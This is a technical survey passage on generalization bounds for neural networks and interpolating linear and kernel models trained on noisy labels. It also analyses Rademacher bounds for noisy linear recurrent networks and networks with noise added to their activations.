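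Training can only add to the path-norm, so the constants set a minimum for the bound. With δ = 0.01, this minimum is about 0.12 on the MNIST task and 0.14 on the CIFAR-10 task. The reported bounds therefore lie between those values and 1. If a trained network had an actual gap of 0.01 on MNIST, the bound would be at least about 12 times that gap.

A bound on test error adds the training loss to the bound on the gap. Training stopped when the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the MNIST images or 50 through the CIFAR-10 images. The ramp loss can be higher than the training error, so the bound on test error may exceed 1 even when the bound on the gap is just below 1.

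This was the only bound in the comparison to stay below 1 in every setting, but other methods had already given informative bounds for shallow networks. *Non-Vacuous Generalisation Bounds for Shallow Neural Networks* (Biggs and Guedj, 2022) used PAC-Bayes theory to obtain such bounds on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset with images of clothing. The networks had smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, and the bounds applied to ordinary trained weights, not only to randomly drawn ones. The newer result shows that a Rademacher bound can also fall below 1 for a very wide network.

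### Depth, more classes and noisy labels

The path-norm proof works for one hidden layer, and extending it to deep or convolutional networks is an open problem. In a deeper network, the inputs to the later layers change during training, so how far a later unit's weights move no longer determines how much its output changes. Both experiments had only two classes. The theorem allows more, but the term for the untrained hidden units then grows with the square root of their number, and the path-norm adds up the output weights for every class.

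The experiments also used the original labels and did not require the networks to fit all of them. Noisy labels would be a harder test. If the norm limits let the class fit every labelling of the sample with a margin of at least 1, then for each pattern of random signs, some network's scores have a correlation of at least 1 with that pattern. R is therefore at least 1, and the bound is at least 2. Refining the path-norm cannot avoid this as long as the bound uses the complexity of the scores and γ = 1. The calculation from y′H⁻¹y also gave 2 for random labels.

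## Linear and kernel models that fit noisy labels exactly

Real labels are usually only partly random, but a model that fits them all exactly also fits the random part. Linear regression can do this when it has more features than training examples, and it is simple enough that theorists can calculate both the bound and the true error.

In regression, the loss is the squared error, (prediction − label)². If the labels contain independent random errors with variance σ², no predictor has a risk below σ². A model that interpolates has zero training loss, so its gap equals its risk and is also at least σ². When there are more coordinates than examples, many weight vectors interpolate. The usual choice is the shortest one, the *minimum-norm interpolator*, which gradient descent finds if it starts from zero.

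### Why noisy labels make the norm grow

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, study inputs with "junk features". Each input has a few signal coordinates with variance 1, which determine the label up to random error, and a huge number of junk coordinates unrelated to the label. The junk coordinates are independent Gaussian variables whose variances add up to λ. The junk part of every input therefore has a squared length close to λ, and the junk parts of different inputs are almost perpendicular.

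Suppose the signal weights are already correct. The junk weights then have to fit the label errors ξ₁, …, ξₙ. The shortest vector that does so is (ξ₁j₁ + … + ξₙjₙ)/λ, where jᵢ is the junk part of the i-th input. Since the junk parts are nearly perpendicular, its squared length is

(ξ₁² + … + ξₙ²)/λ ≈ σ²n/λ

The squared norm B² therefore grows in proportion to the number of noisy labels, n, so the growth in B cancels the √n in the denominator of the linear bound R ≤ B·C/√n. When λ is large, the squared input length C² is about λ, and the bound stays at about σ however much data there is. Without label noise, the norm stays near that of the true weights, and the bound shrinks like √(λ/n).

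The table uses one signal coordinate with weight 1, σ² = 0.25 for the noisy labels, λ = √n, and the limit of infinitely many junk coordinates.

| Examples | Labels | Norm of the solution | Limit on R | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | clean | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | noisy | 5.1 | 0.51 | 0.2501 |
| 1,000,000 | clean | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000,000 | noisy | 15.8 | 0.50 | 0.2500 |

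The risk with noisy labels is almost exactly 0.25, the unavoidable minimum. As in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the memorised noise hardly affects predictions on new inputs.

R measures the complexity of the predictions, so bounding the risk also requires the slope of the loss. Squared error has no finite Lipschitz constant, but its slope is at most 2(Q + T) if predictions are at most Q in size and labels at most T. The Rademacher bound is then 4(Q + T)·R. With 10,000 examples, the largest label is almost always above 4, so the bound is above 8, while predicting zero for every input would give a risk of 1.25.

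A better treatment of the loss would not make this bound tight. Zhou and colleagues prove that the largest absolute gap among all weight vectors with norm no larger than the interpolator's tends to infinity with n, because a ball that large contains vectors with huge weights in directions where the sample variance differs from the true variance. They also show that even if the class is chosen with full knowledge of the data and the method, any two-sided bound is at least 3σ² in the limit, three times the actual gap. The proof reverses the junk coordinates, as Nagarajan and Kolter reversed their noise.

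### Kernel machines with added label noise

Belkin and colleagues measured the same growth in kernel machines. They used six real datasets of images, speech and newsgroup posts, and two synthetic ones with 50 coordinates and a known noise level. For the experiments on norms, they used the Gaussian kernel and replaced some labels with random ones.

In one synthetic dataset, a straight boundary could separate the two classes almost perfectly. Randomising 1% of the labels increased the norm more than tenfold, but the test error was only about 1%. In the other, the classes overlapped so much that even the best possible classifier would be wrong 15.9% of the time, and extra noise hardly changed the norm. Similarly, in the real data, noise in 1% of the labels greatly increased the norm on MNIST, whose digits are mostly unambiguous, while 10% made little difference on TIMIT, a collection of speech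 sounds that are hard to tell apart.

Test error rose by roughly the amount of noise added. The table compares the Gaussian kernel on MNIST with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image and so also fits every training label.

| Training images | Kernel, original labels | Kernel, 10% random | Nearest neighbour, original labels | Nearest neighbour, 10% random |
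| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 9.4% | 21.0% | 14.6% | 28.9% |
| 3,000 | 4.1% | 14.0% | 7.7% | 22.8% |
| 15,000 | 2.1% | 12.2% | 4.6% | 21.2% |

With 10% random labels, the lowest possible error is about 9%, and a classifier that was wrong on 2.1% of the original labels would be wrong on 10.9% of the noisy ones. Fitting the wrong training labels therefore raised the kernel machine's error by only about 1.3 percentage points with 15,000 images. The nearest-neighbour classifier's error rose far more, because it assigns each wrong label to all the images closest to the mislabelled one.

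Belkin and colleagues also prove that the norm has to grow. Suppose the inputs come from a bounded region with d dimensions and the labels are noisy. With high probability, any function that fits all n labels with the Gaussian kernel, and has a margin of at least t on a fixed share of them, then has a norm above

A·exp(B·n^(1/d))

where A and B are positive constants that depend on t. The proof uses uniform convergence. In a small ball of functions, the training loss must be close to the true loss, which label noise keeps above zero, so no function in the ball can fit all the labels. The capacity of the ball grows only like a power of the logarithm of its radius, so the radius has to become enormous before the ball contains a function that fits everything.

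Most bounds for kernel machines contain a positive power of the norm divided by a power of n. If the norm grows almost exponentially with n, these bounds go to infinity while the test error stays near the noise rate. Some bounds depend only on the logarithm of the norm, but they include an accuracy parameter that rules out exact interpolation. However, the theorem is of little use for high-dimensional data at ordinary sample sizes. With 50 dimensions, raising n from 100 to 10,000 increases n^(1/d) only from 1.10 to 1.20. The measured norms are better evidence that the norm grows in these experiments.

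### How much room label noise leaves

Even a bound that stayed finite could be informative only within a narrow range. Suppose a share p of the labels is random and the rest are perfectly predictable. With k equally common classes, the lowest possible test error is p(k − 1)/k, and guessing gives an error of (k − 1)/k. A classifier that fits all its training labels has zero training error, so the gap between its test and training error equals its test error. An informative bound on that gap has to lie between the lowest possible error and the error from guessing, so it can be at most 1/p times the actual gap.

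With 10% random labels, a bound could be ten times the gap and still be informative. With 50%, it can be at most twice the gap, so the factor of 2 in the Rademacher theorem could be enough to make it uninformative. With 80% random labels on MNIST, an informative bound would have to lie between 72% and 90%. Belkin and colleagues found that interpolating kernel machines still performed well above chance at that noise level, but they knew of no complexity-based bound with constants tight enough to show it. They called for a theory that does not rely on norms. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) similarly takes their results as evidence that the minimum norm cannot explain why these models work, and that the structure of the kernel probably matters.

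### Exact results for linear regression

Label noise does not always leave the actual error near its minimum. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculate the limiting norm and risk of the minimum-norm interpolator as the number of examples n and the number of coordinates p grow in proportion. If all the coordinates are independent with variance 1, and the true weight vector has length r, then for p > n

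squared norm → r²·n/p + σ²·n/(p − n)

risk → σ² + r²·(1 − n/p) + σ²·n/(p − n)

The second term of the risk comes from the signal that the interpolator misses, and the third comes from fitting the label noise. The table uses p = 10,000, r = 1, and σ² = 0.25 for the noisy labels.

| Examples | Squared norm, clean | Squared norm, noisy | Risk, clean | Risk, noisy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
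| 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 9,000 | 0.90 | 3.15 | 0.10 | 2.60 |
| 9,900 | 0.99 | 25.7 | 0.01 | 25.0 |

More data steadily reduce the risk when the labels are clean, but when they are noisy, the risk eventually rises sharply as the number of examples approaches the number of coordinates. The interpolator then has barely enough coordinates to fit all the label errors and needs very large weights to do it, so the larger norm correctly indicates a higher risk. Adding more coordinates lowers the norm again because the interpolator can spread the errors over more weights. But when all coordinates have the same variance, this also spreads the signal over too many weights, and the risk approaches that of predicting zero.

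Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, work out when this trade-off disappears. Overfitting is *benign* if a model fits noisy training labels exactly and still has a risk close to the lowest possible. Their theorem covers inputs built from independent components with light, Gaussian-like tails. List the variances of the inputs along their principal directions from largest to smallest, and set aside the first k. Choose the smallest k for which the remaining variances add up to at least a constant times n times the largest of them. Up to constants, label noise then adds

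σ²·(k/n + n/N)

to the risk, where N is the effective number of remaining directions, (sum of their variances)²/(sum of their squared variances). If those variances are all equal, N is simply their number. If k is more than a fixed fraction of n, the damage is at least a constant times σ².

Benign overfitting therefore requires few important directions and far more than n unimportant ones with similar variances. The total variance must also be small compared with n, so that the interpolator can still recover the signal. The junk features meet these conditions. With 10,000 examples, one signal coordinate and 10 million junk coordinates, k/n + n/N is about 0.0011. The equal-variance model fails the condition on total variance, because its total variance p is larger than n.

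Noise in the inputs can create the unimportant directions that let a model fit label errors with little harm to its predictions. Bartlett and colleagues consider inputs whose variances fall off exponentially across directions, which leaves too few such directions. Adding a little independent noise to every coordinate makes overfitting benign if there are many more coordinates than examples, and if the total variance of the added noise is small compared with the number of examples n, but not exponentially small. The added noise changes the actual gap between training and test error as well as any bound on it.

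### Bounds computed from the learned model alone

The conditions for benign overfitting involve the true variances of the inputs, which a learner does not usually know. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, ask whether a bound can avoid using these variances. They consider any bound on the *excess risk*, the risk minus the lowest possible risk, that uses only the learned weights, the sample size and the failure probability δ. The bound must hold for all data distributions with light tails on a fixed scale, and it must not get much worse when the sample grows by up to a factor of two.

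For every such bound, there are distributions with Gaussian inputs on which the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator is at most a constant divided by √n, with probability at least 1 − δ. Yet for most sample sizes, the bound exceeds a fixed positive constant with probability at least 1/2. The result applies however one derives the bound, with or without Rademacher complexity.

The proof compares two settings that produce the same learned models. In the first, the inputs are Gaussian, so a new input never coincides with a training input. In the second, only 2n inputs exist, and the learner draws enough examples to see about half of them. About 35% of the 2n inputs appear exactly once in the sample. On these, the interpolator fits one noisy label exactly, which adds σ² to its expected loss on a fresh label for the same input. The excess risk in this second setting is therefore at least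 about 0.35σ².

Some inputs appear more than once in the second world, and the minimum-norm solution fits the average of each repeated input's labels. Bartlett and Long give the labels in the first world the same mixture of averages, so that the learned weights and the number of distinct examples have the same distribution in both worlds. A bound that depends only on these quantities therefore also has the same distribution in both. It has to be large in the second world, where the model has higher risk, so it is also large in the first. In this argument, the two worlds differ in risk because of label noise, since copying a training label would do no harm if the labels were noiseless.

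### Counting only the models that interpolate

Zhou and colleagues avoid the failure of two-sided bounds by considering the largest risk only among weight vectors that fit the sample exactly and have length at most B. This class depends on the sample, but theorists have long used this kind of uniform convergence for learning without label noise. A one-sided bound is enough because the training loss is zero.

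They suggest that the largest risk is at most about

B²·(average squared input length)/n

This is the square of the earlier limit on R. In the noisy junk-features case with 10,000 examples, it gives 0.26, compared with an actual risk of 0.25 and a standard Rademacher bound above 8. It is tighter than the standard bound because squared error has zero slope at a perfect fit, so the largest prediction and label no longer enter the bound.

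The constant in front has to be 1, since a factor of five would put the bound above the risk of predicting zero. Zhou and colleagues cite a general bound from 2010 that has the right form but a factor of 200,000·log³(n). At n = 10,000, that factor would turn 0.26 into about 40 million.

For junk features, they prove an exact version, in which the largest risk among interpolators with norm at most α times the minimum tends to α²σ². Any two interpolators differ by a vector that gives zero on every training input, and predictions along such a direction have a variance of at most about λ/n per unit of squared length. Within the norm limit, the squared distance from the minimum-norm interpolator is at most (α² − 1)·σ²n/λ, so the difference adds at most about (α² − 1)·σ² to the risk. Training rarely finds the exact minimum, so it is useful to know that an interpolator with a norm 10% above it has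 a risk of at most 1.21σ² in the limit.

*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) extends the bound to Gaussian inputs with any pattern of variances, at the expense of a multiplicative factor that tends to 1 as n grows. The paper also bounds the minimum norm, and combining the two results recovers the conditions for benign overfitting. Uniform convergence can therefore explain why these models predict well despite fitting noisy labels, and a low norm is part of the explanation.

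The finite-sample guarantee is weaker than the limit. Its correction factor contains a constant that the paper bounds above by 66. With that value, one signal coordinate and δ = 0.01, the theorem applies to the junk-features example only from about 43,000 samples, where the factor is 2. Reducing the factor to 1.1 would take about 4.3 million samples.

Label noise raises this bound and the actual gap by almost the same amount. In the junk-features example with 10,000 examples, noise raises the bound from 0.010 to 0.26 and the gap from 0.0001 to 0.25. The looseness, measured as the bound minus the gap, stays near 0.01, while the ratio of the bound to the gap falls from about 100 to 1.05.

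For inputs with equal variances, the exact formulas of Hastie and colleagues reduce the limiting bound to r² + σ²·p/(p − n). This bound exceeds the true risk by r²·n/p at every noise level. It is always at least r² + σ², the risk of predicting zero, so it never shows that the model has learned anything. In the table above, with 5,000 noisy examples, the bound is 1.5, the true risk is 1.0, and the risk of predicting zero is 1.25.

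Koehler and colleagues explain why their result is consistent with Bartlett and Long's theorem. That theorem concerns excess risk and rules out bounds that use neither the training loss nor the noise variance. Their bound uses the fact that the training loss is zero, and it bounds the whole generalization gap, including the σ² that no predictor can avoid. It also holds only for Gaussian inputs, so it doesn't have to hold in the case with 2n possible inputs.

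For some norms, whether fitting label errors is harmless depends on the distribution of the features as well as the noise level. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) proves that minimum-norm interpolation can be benign for many non-Gaussian distributions with independent, light-tailed coordinates. The result covers the Euclidean norm and the largest absolute weight, a norm that some versions of the Adam optimiser favour. It fails for the sum of absolute weights. For that norm, Koehler and colleagues had shown benign overfitting with Gaussian junk features, if their number grows faster than exponentially with n. When the coordinates equal plus or minus a constant, however, the excess risk can grow like σ²·log n.

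### Networks trained on corrupted labels

Koehler and colleagues leave extending their bound to deep networks as an open challenge. Recent findings on how label noise affects networks are less consistent. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) reports an experiment with a two-layer network of 400 hidden units, trained on 4,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of cats and dogs. The main term of its bound adds up the size of the loss gradients during training. Both this term and the actual gap rose with the share of random labels. The paper attributes this to noisier labels keeping the gradients larger, much as label errors require a longer weight vector in linear regression.

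By contrast, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) finds that a trained network's Lipschitz constant fell steadily as uniform label noise increased from 0 to 100%. Its analysis assumes that random labels cancel out on average and so only weaken the training signal. This is reasonable for a network that learns the average pattern, but fails once a network memorises individual labels. Label noise need not raise a norm-based bound if the network does not fit the noise.

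In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) study networks that fit noisy labels, drawing the weights at random from all settings that fit the training labels to within a small tolerance, with no preference for small norms. Suppose a much smaller network can represent the true function, and an adversary corrupts a share ε of the labels by a limited amount. For suitably deep networks of width W, the probability of a wrong prediction on a new input is then at most about W·ε, omitting constants and logarithms. This is called *tempered* overfitting because the guaranteed error stays proportional to the noise instead of vanishing. The guarantee is still loose for wide networks, since W·ε reaches 1 when W = 100 and 1% of the labels are corrupted.

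Litman and Guo give a reason the fitted noise may do less damage than this. In their theory, a real pattern pushes a network's test predictions in a consistent direction, so its effect grows in proportion to training time. The effect of random variation between small batches grows only like the square root of training time, and the consistent push from label noise shrinks like 1/√n as the number of training examples n grows. The 1/√n rate assumes that replacing training examples changes the gradients very little, which is harder to justify for a network that has memorised individual labels.

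## A recurrent network whose bound tightens as noise is added

Unlike label noise, which affects a network only through training, noise inside the network also disturbs every prediction the trained network makes. In *Path Classification by Stochastic Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bartolomaeus, Boutaib and colleagues (2021) proved a Rademacher bound for a small network with internal noise and found that the bound came closer to the measured gap as they increased the noise.

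A recurrent network reads its input over time and feeds its own activity back into itself. The inputs here are paths, which are quantities that vary over time, such as the sound features of a spoken vowel, and the task is to sort them into two classes. The network has 50 units, whose activities a(t) start at zero and follow

da = (−a + W·a + U·x(t)) dt + N dB

where x(t) is the input path. The term −a makes each unit's activity fade, W·a passes signals between units, and U·x(t) feeds in the input. B is Brownian motion, which gives the units random pushes at every instant, and the matrix N sets the size and direction of the pushes. At the final time T, the network computes a score w·a(T) + b, where w has length 1, and predicts the label +1 or −1 from its sign. The connections W are random and stay fixed, so training adjusts only U, w and b.

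Bartolomaeus and colleagues leave out the usual nonlinear activation function to get exact formulas. (*On the Role of Noise in the Sample Complexity of Learning* (2023), discussed in the next section, covers nonlinear recurrent networks with noise.) In a linear network the random pushes add up, so the final activity is Gaussian. Its mean μ is a weighted average of the input path. Its covariance matrix Q is the same for every path and does not depend on U, w or b, so training cannot reduce the noise in the units.

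### From a yes-or-no decision to a smooth probability

The score is also Gaussian, with mean w·μ + b and variance w′Qw. For a path with label y, the probability of a wrong prediction is therefore

Φ(−y·(w·μ + b)/√(w′Qw))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. Bartolomaeus and colleagues use this probability as the loss. If the mean score is two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, the loss is 0.023. It is 0.5 if the mean score is zero, and 0.977 if the mean is two standard deviations on the wrong side.

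The noise therefore smooths the error as the ramp loss does, but the resulting curve is the network's actual error rate rather than a substitute for it. The steepest slope of Φ is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4.

The same limit holds for decisions of any shape. Take any function f with values between 0 and 1, add Gaussian noise of scale s to its input, and average the result:

g(x) = average of f(x + s·Z)

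where Z has independent standard normal coordinates. If x moves in some direction, g changes at a rate equal to the average of f(x + s·Z)·Z₁/s, where Z₁ is the component of Z in that direction. This average is largest if f is 1 wherever Z₁ is positive and 0 elsewhere. It then equals the average of the positive part of Z₁, divided by s, which is 1/(s·√(2π)). The Lipschitz constant of g is therefore at most 1/(s·√(2π)), however jagged f may be. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) gives this derivation for s = 1, and adds that the constant is smaller still if f has a Lipschitz constant of its own.

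This fact underlies *randomized smoothing*, a defence against small, deliberately chosen changes to an input. The defence runs a classifier on many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. It works with any classifier, but it needs a lot of computation and its guarantees hold only with a chosen probability (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*).

A class with a small Lipschitz constant can still be complex. Suppose 10,000 training inputs lie at least 10 noise scales apart. A nearest-neighbour rule can give them any labels, and noise moves a given input closer to another training input than to its original position less than 0.3% of the time. The smoothed class can therefore fit random labels almost perfectly. A useful bound also needs a limit on how far apart the network can push its inputs, so Bartolomaeus and colleagues limit the weights.

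### Deriving the bound

Let the hypothesis class contain all networks in which |b| is at most β and the spectral norm of U is at most u. Let C be the largest size of any input path, where the squared size is the integral of ‖x(t)‖² over time. The fixed connections W contribute a factor G, the square root of the integral over time of ‖exp((W − I)·t)‖², where I is the identity matrix. It measures how strongly the network can retain and amplify past input. The mean score of any network in the class then lies between −Z and Z, where

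Z = β + u·C·G

To bound the Rademacher complexity of the losses, we remove Φ with the contraction lemma, which leaves a factor of 1/√(2π). The labels drop out, as they did for the zero-one loss. The remaining term is the signed sum of the mean scores, divided by the noise in the score, √(w′Qw). Since w has length 1, this noise is at least √λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Q.

The rest is close to the calculation for linear models. The offset b multiplies the sum of the n random signs, whose average absolute value is at most √n, so it contributes at most β·√n. For the other part of the score, the network is linear, so adding up the signed means is the same as feeding in the signed sum of the paths. This combined path has an average size of at most C·√n, and the network can amplify it by at most u·G. Dividing by n gives

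R ≤ Z/√(2πλn)

Bartolomaeus and colleagues insert this into a two-sided version of the general theorem that has larger constants than the version used so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

|gap| ≤ 4Z/√(2πλn) + (2 + 5·√(log(2/δ)/2))/√n

The first term is the complexity term. Multiplying N by a noise scale s multiplies every eigenvalue of Q by s², so doubling s halves this term. The second term, the confidence term, does not contain λ and stays the same.

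The formula is easier to read in terms of r = Z/√λ, which is the largest possible mean score measured in units of the weakest noise. With δ = 0.01, the bound is about

(1.6·r + 10.14)/√n

The bound is finite only if the units carry noise in every direction. If some direction has no noise, λ is 0, and training could choose w along that direction and return to a decision without noise. Even when every direction has some noise, the bound uses only the noise in the weakest direction, so it is looser than necessary for a network whose score picks up more noise than that.

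### Adding noise is the same as shrinking the weights

Bartolomaeus and colleagues point out that scaling up the noise is equivalent to scaling down the weights. If we multiply U, b and N by the same number, every score is multiplied by it and no prediction changes. A network with noise scale 2 and a limit of 1 on its input weights therefore has the same error rates as one with noise scale 1 and a limit of 1/2, provided the offset also halves.

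The complexity term therefore falls for the same reason that it falls in any norm-based bound when the weights are smaller. The noise scale acts like the margin γ in the ramp loss, whose slope equals the maximum slope of the noisy loss when γ is about 2.5 times the noise in the score. But more noise causes actual errors, whereas a larger γ only counts some correct predictions as partial errors.

The equivalence also explains why the theorem needs limits on the weights. Suppose a network's mean scores for all training paths are on the correct side of zero. Multiplying U and b by a growing factor then moves the means away from zero while the noise stays the same, so the training error tends to 0. Without a limit, training would make the mean scores large relative to any fixed amount of noise, and the complexity term would grow with the weights. In the experiments, Bartolomaeus and colleagues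 set the limit on U to 1 and varied only the noise scale.

### Experiments on vowels and synthetic paths

One dataset contained recordings of Japanese vowels, each a series of 12 sound features, and the network had to tell two male speakers apart. The other contained synthetic paths with five coordinates, each a sum of sine and cosine waves. The coefficients of these waves came from different but slightly overlapping ranges for the two classes.

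For each noise scale, Bartolomaeus and colleagues trained the network by gradient descent, usually from five random starting points, and kept the solution with the lowest training loss. They held back 30% of the paths for testing. Since the predictions are random, they simulated the noise ten times and averaged the accuracy. They also measured the same networks' accuracy with the noise switched off.

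| Data | Noise scale | Accuracy with noise | Accuracy with noise off | Accuracy with noise, after training on partly wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vowels | 1 | 99.21% | 100% | 99.21% |
| Vowels | 1.5 | 95.00% | 97.37% | 95.79% |
| Vowels | 2.5 | 75.26% | 97.37% | 83.95% |
| Synthetic | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Synthetic | 4 | 94.83% | 100% | 92.83% |
| Synthetic | 6 | 79.83% | 100% | 76.67% |

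On both datasets, the difference between the bound and the measured gap shrank as the noise grew, although Bartolomaeus and colleagues call the bound "very loose". Over the same range of noise levels, the accuracy of the noisy network fell from 99% to 75% on the vowels and from 100% to 80% on the synthetic paths.

With the noise off, the networks were still almost perfect, so most of the lost accuracy came from noise during prediction. The theorem covers only noisy predictions, but one can derive a weaker guarantee for networks that train with noise and predict without it. If the mean score for a path is on the wrong side of zero, the noisy network is wrong on that path at least half the time. The test error with the noise off is therefore at most twice the noisy test error, and so at most twice any upper bound on the noisy test error.

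The last column of the table comes from networks trained with 10% wrong labels on the vowels and 15% on the synthetic paths. Accuracy on correct test labels changed little in most cases. The wrong labels are unlikely to have caused the rise from 75% to 84% on the vowels. Training may have found a better solution from its random starting points. Accuracy was stable partly because a single example's loss can never exceed 1, so leaving a mislabelled path on the wrong side can add less to the total loss than moving the boundary closer to many correctly labelled ones.

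If 10% of the labels in new data are also wrong, a test error of 0.8% becomes about 10.6%. But a network that ignores the wrong labels has a similar error on its training data, so the actual gap between its training and test error stays small, unlike in the interpolating models discussed earlier. Wrong labels also don't change the complexity term unless they change the offset limit β.

### The part of the bound that noise cannot reduce

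Bartolomaeus and colleagues plot the bound without giving its value. With δ = 0.01, as in their experiments, the confidence term alone is 10.14/√n, which exceeds 1 when there are fewer than 103 training examples, however large the noise.

The vowel accuracies move in steps of 1/38, which implies 38 test paths and about 88 training paths. The confidence term is then 1.08, so the bound was vacuous at every noise scale. The paper and its journal version, Boutaib (2022), both give 70 synthetic paths per class, or 140 in total. Holding back 30% for testing would leave 98 for training and make the confidence term 1.02. However, the synthetic accuracies move in steps of 1/60, which suggests 60 test paths out of 200. The 140 paths may therefore be the training set alone, in which case the confidence term would be 0.86.

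We can also calculate a minimum for the complexity term from the accuracies. In a class with signal-to-noise limit r, every network's error on every path is at least Φ(−r), so r must be at least 1.64 for a network to be wrong only 5% of the time. For the table, we put this minimum r into the formula for the bound.

| Data | Noise scale | Average error with noise | Bound, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
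| Vowels, 88 training paths | 1 | 0.8% | 1.49 |
| Vowels, 88 training paths | 1.5 | 5.0% | 1.36 |
| Vowels, 88 training paths | 2.5 | 24.7% | 1.20 |
| Synthetic, 98 or 140 training paths | 2 | 0% | 1.44 or 1.20 |
| Synthetic, 98 or 140 training paths | 4 | 5.2% | 1.29 or 1.08 |
| Synthetic, 98 or 140 training paths | 6 | 20.2% | 1.16 or 0.97 |

For the synthetic data at noise scale 2, the calculation uses an error of 0.5%, because a network with an error that low could make no mistakes in ten simulations. All the values are calculated as if the trained network reached the largest mean score its class allows and picked up only the weakest noise. Real networks are unlikely to do either, so the plotted bounds were probably much higher. Only one of the six settings could have had a bound below 1, and the network in that setting was wrong on a fifth of its predictions.

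The plotted values are also hard to treat as guarantees because the theorem requires limits chosen in advance. Bartolomaeus and colleagues instead set β to the largest offset that training produced, and C to the largest path size in the whole dataset, including the test paths. The sequence of limits used earlier for weight norms would fix the problem with β.

Most of the confidence term comes from the constants in the general theorem. *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets* (Mohri) proves the version used earlier, whose confidence term at n = 98 is 0.49 instead of 1.02. That version bounds the gap in one direction, but bounding it in both raises the term only to about 0.51. *Generalization Bounds of Spiking Neural Networks via Rademacher Complexity* (Zhang and Zhou, 2026) uses the same term, multiplied by the largest possible loss, for networks whose units communicate in brief pulses.

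Mohri also gives a version of the bound that uses the expected complexity and has an even smaller confidence term, √(log(1/δ)/(2n)), or 0.15 at n = 98. The limit on R derived above depends on the data only through C, so it holds for every sample and therefore also for the expected complexity. With only about 100 training examples, constants like those in the confidence term determine whether a bound can fall below 1.

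### What unlimited noise does to the gap

As the noise grows without limit, r tends to 0 and every loss tends to Φ(0) = 1/2, so the network approaches random guessing whatever its weights and input. Its training and test errors both tend to 1/2, and the actual gap between them tends to 0. The complexity term also tends to 0, which leaves only the confidence term in the bound.

This observation gives a data-free bound. Every loss in the class lies between Φ(−r) and Φ(r), so the gap cannot exceed 2Φ(r) − 1. With 98 training paths, this data-free bound is always lower than the bound of Bartolomaeus and colleagues, which cannot go below 1.02. With 140 paths, their bound falls below 1 only if r is less than 1.06, and every network in the class is then wrong at least 14% of the time on every path. In that range, the data-free bound is at most 0.71, while theirs is at least 0.86. With fewer than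 about 195 training paths, their theorem cannot improve on the data-free bound at any noise level.

The same problem affects their estimate of how many examples training needs. Their formula gives a sample size at which, with 99% probability, the network with the lowest training error has a risk within 0.1 of the best in the class. Even with unlimited noise, the formula gives about 73,000 examples. In that limit all the networks are equally bad, so no examples are needed to find one within 0.1 of the best.

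With a larger sample, we can see in numbers how adding noise tightens the bound but reduces accuracy. Suppose n = 1,000 and r = 4 at noise scale 1. Suppose also that a trained network has a mean score of 2 on the correct side for every training path and 1.5 for every new path, measured in units of the noise at scale 1. The table shows what happens as the noise changes and the network's weights stay fixed. The last column is the sum of the training error and the bound on the gap.

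| Noise scale | Training error | Test error | Actual gap | Bound on the gap | Bound minus gap | Guaranteed limit on test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.82 |

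The difference between the bound and the gap shrinks at every step, yet the guarantee on test error gets worse once the noise scale is much above 1. With unlimited noise, this difference is smallest, but the guarantee is 0.82 for a network whose test error is known to be 0.50. The ratio of the bound to the gap falls from about 12 at noise scale 1 to about 6 at noise scale 2, then grows without limit because the gap shrinks to zero while the confidence term does not.

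In this example, a moderate amount of noise tightens the bound from 0.72 at noise scale 0.5 to a minimum of about 0.54 near noise scale 1.2, but the actual test error rises throughout. The noise level that minimizes the bound depends on the sample size and the constants.

Random firing leads to the same tradeoff. Zhang and Zhou describe an earlier Rademacher bound for networks of L layers whose units fire at random, in which the complexity is proportional to p^((L+1)/2), where p is the highest firing probability. With three layers, halving p divides this factor by four. The factor reaches zero when the units never fire, but such a network passes on no information about its input.

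## Noise added to the activations of a network

In the linear recurrent network, only large noise tightened the bound noticeably, and the theorem needed limits on the weights. In *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity*, Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2022) studied networks of sigmoid units with Gaussian noise added to the output of every layer. They proved that noise far too small to change any prediction can improve a bound for these networks, with no limit on the size of the weights.

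### Simple layers can make a complex network

Let N(ε) be the covering number of a class, here the length of the shortest list of its functions that comes within ε of every function in it, by root mean square difference on the sample. For a class of losses between 0 and 1,

R ≤ ε + √(log N(ε)/(2n))

Replacing a loss with the nearest one on the list changes its correlation with the random signs by at most ε. The second term bounds the complexity of a list of N functions.

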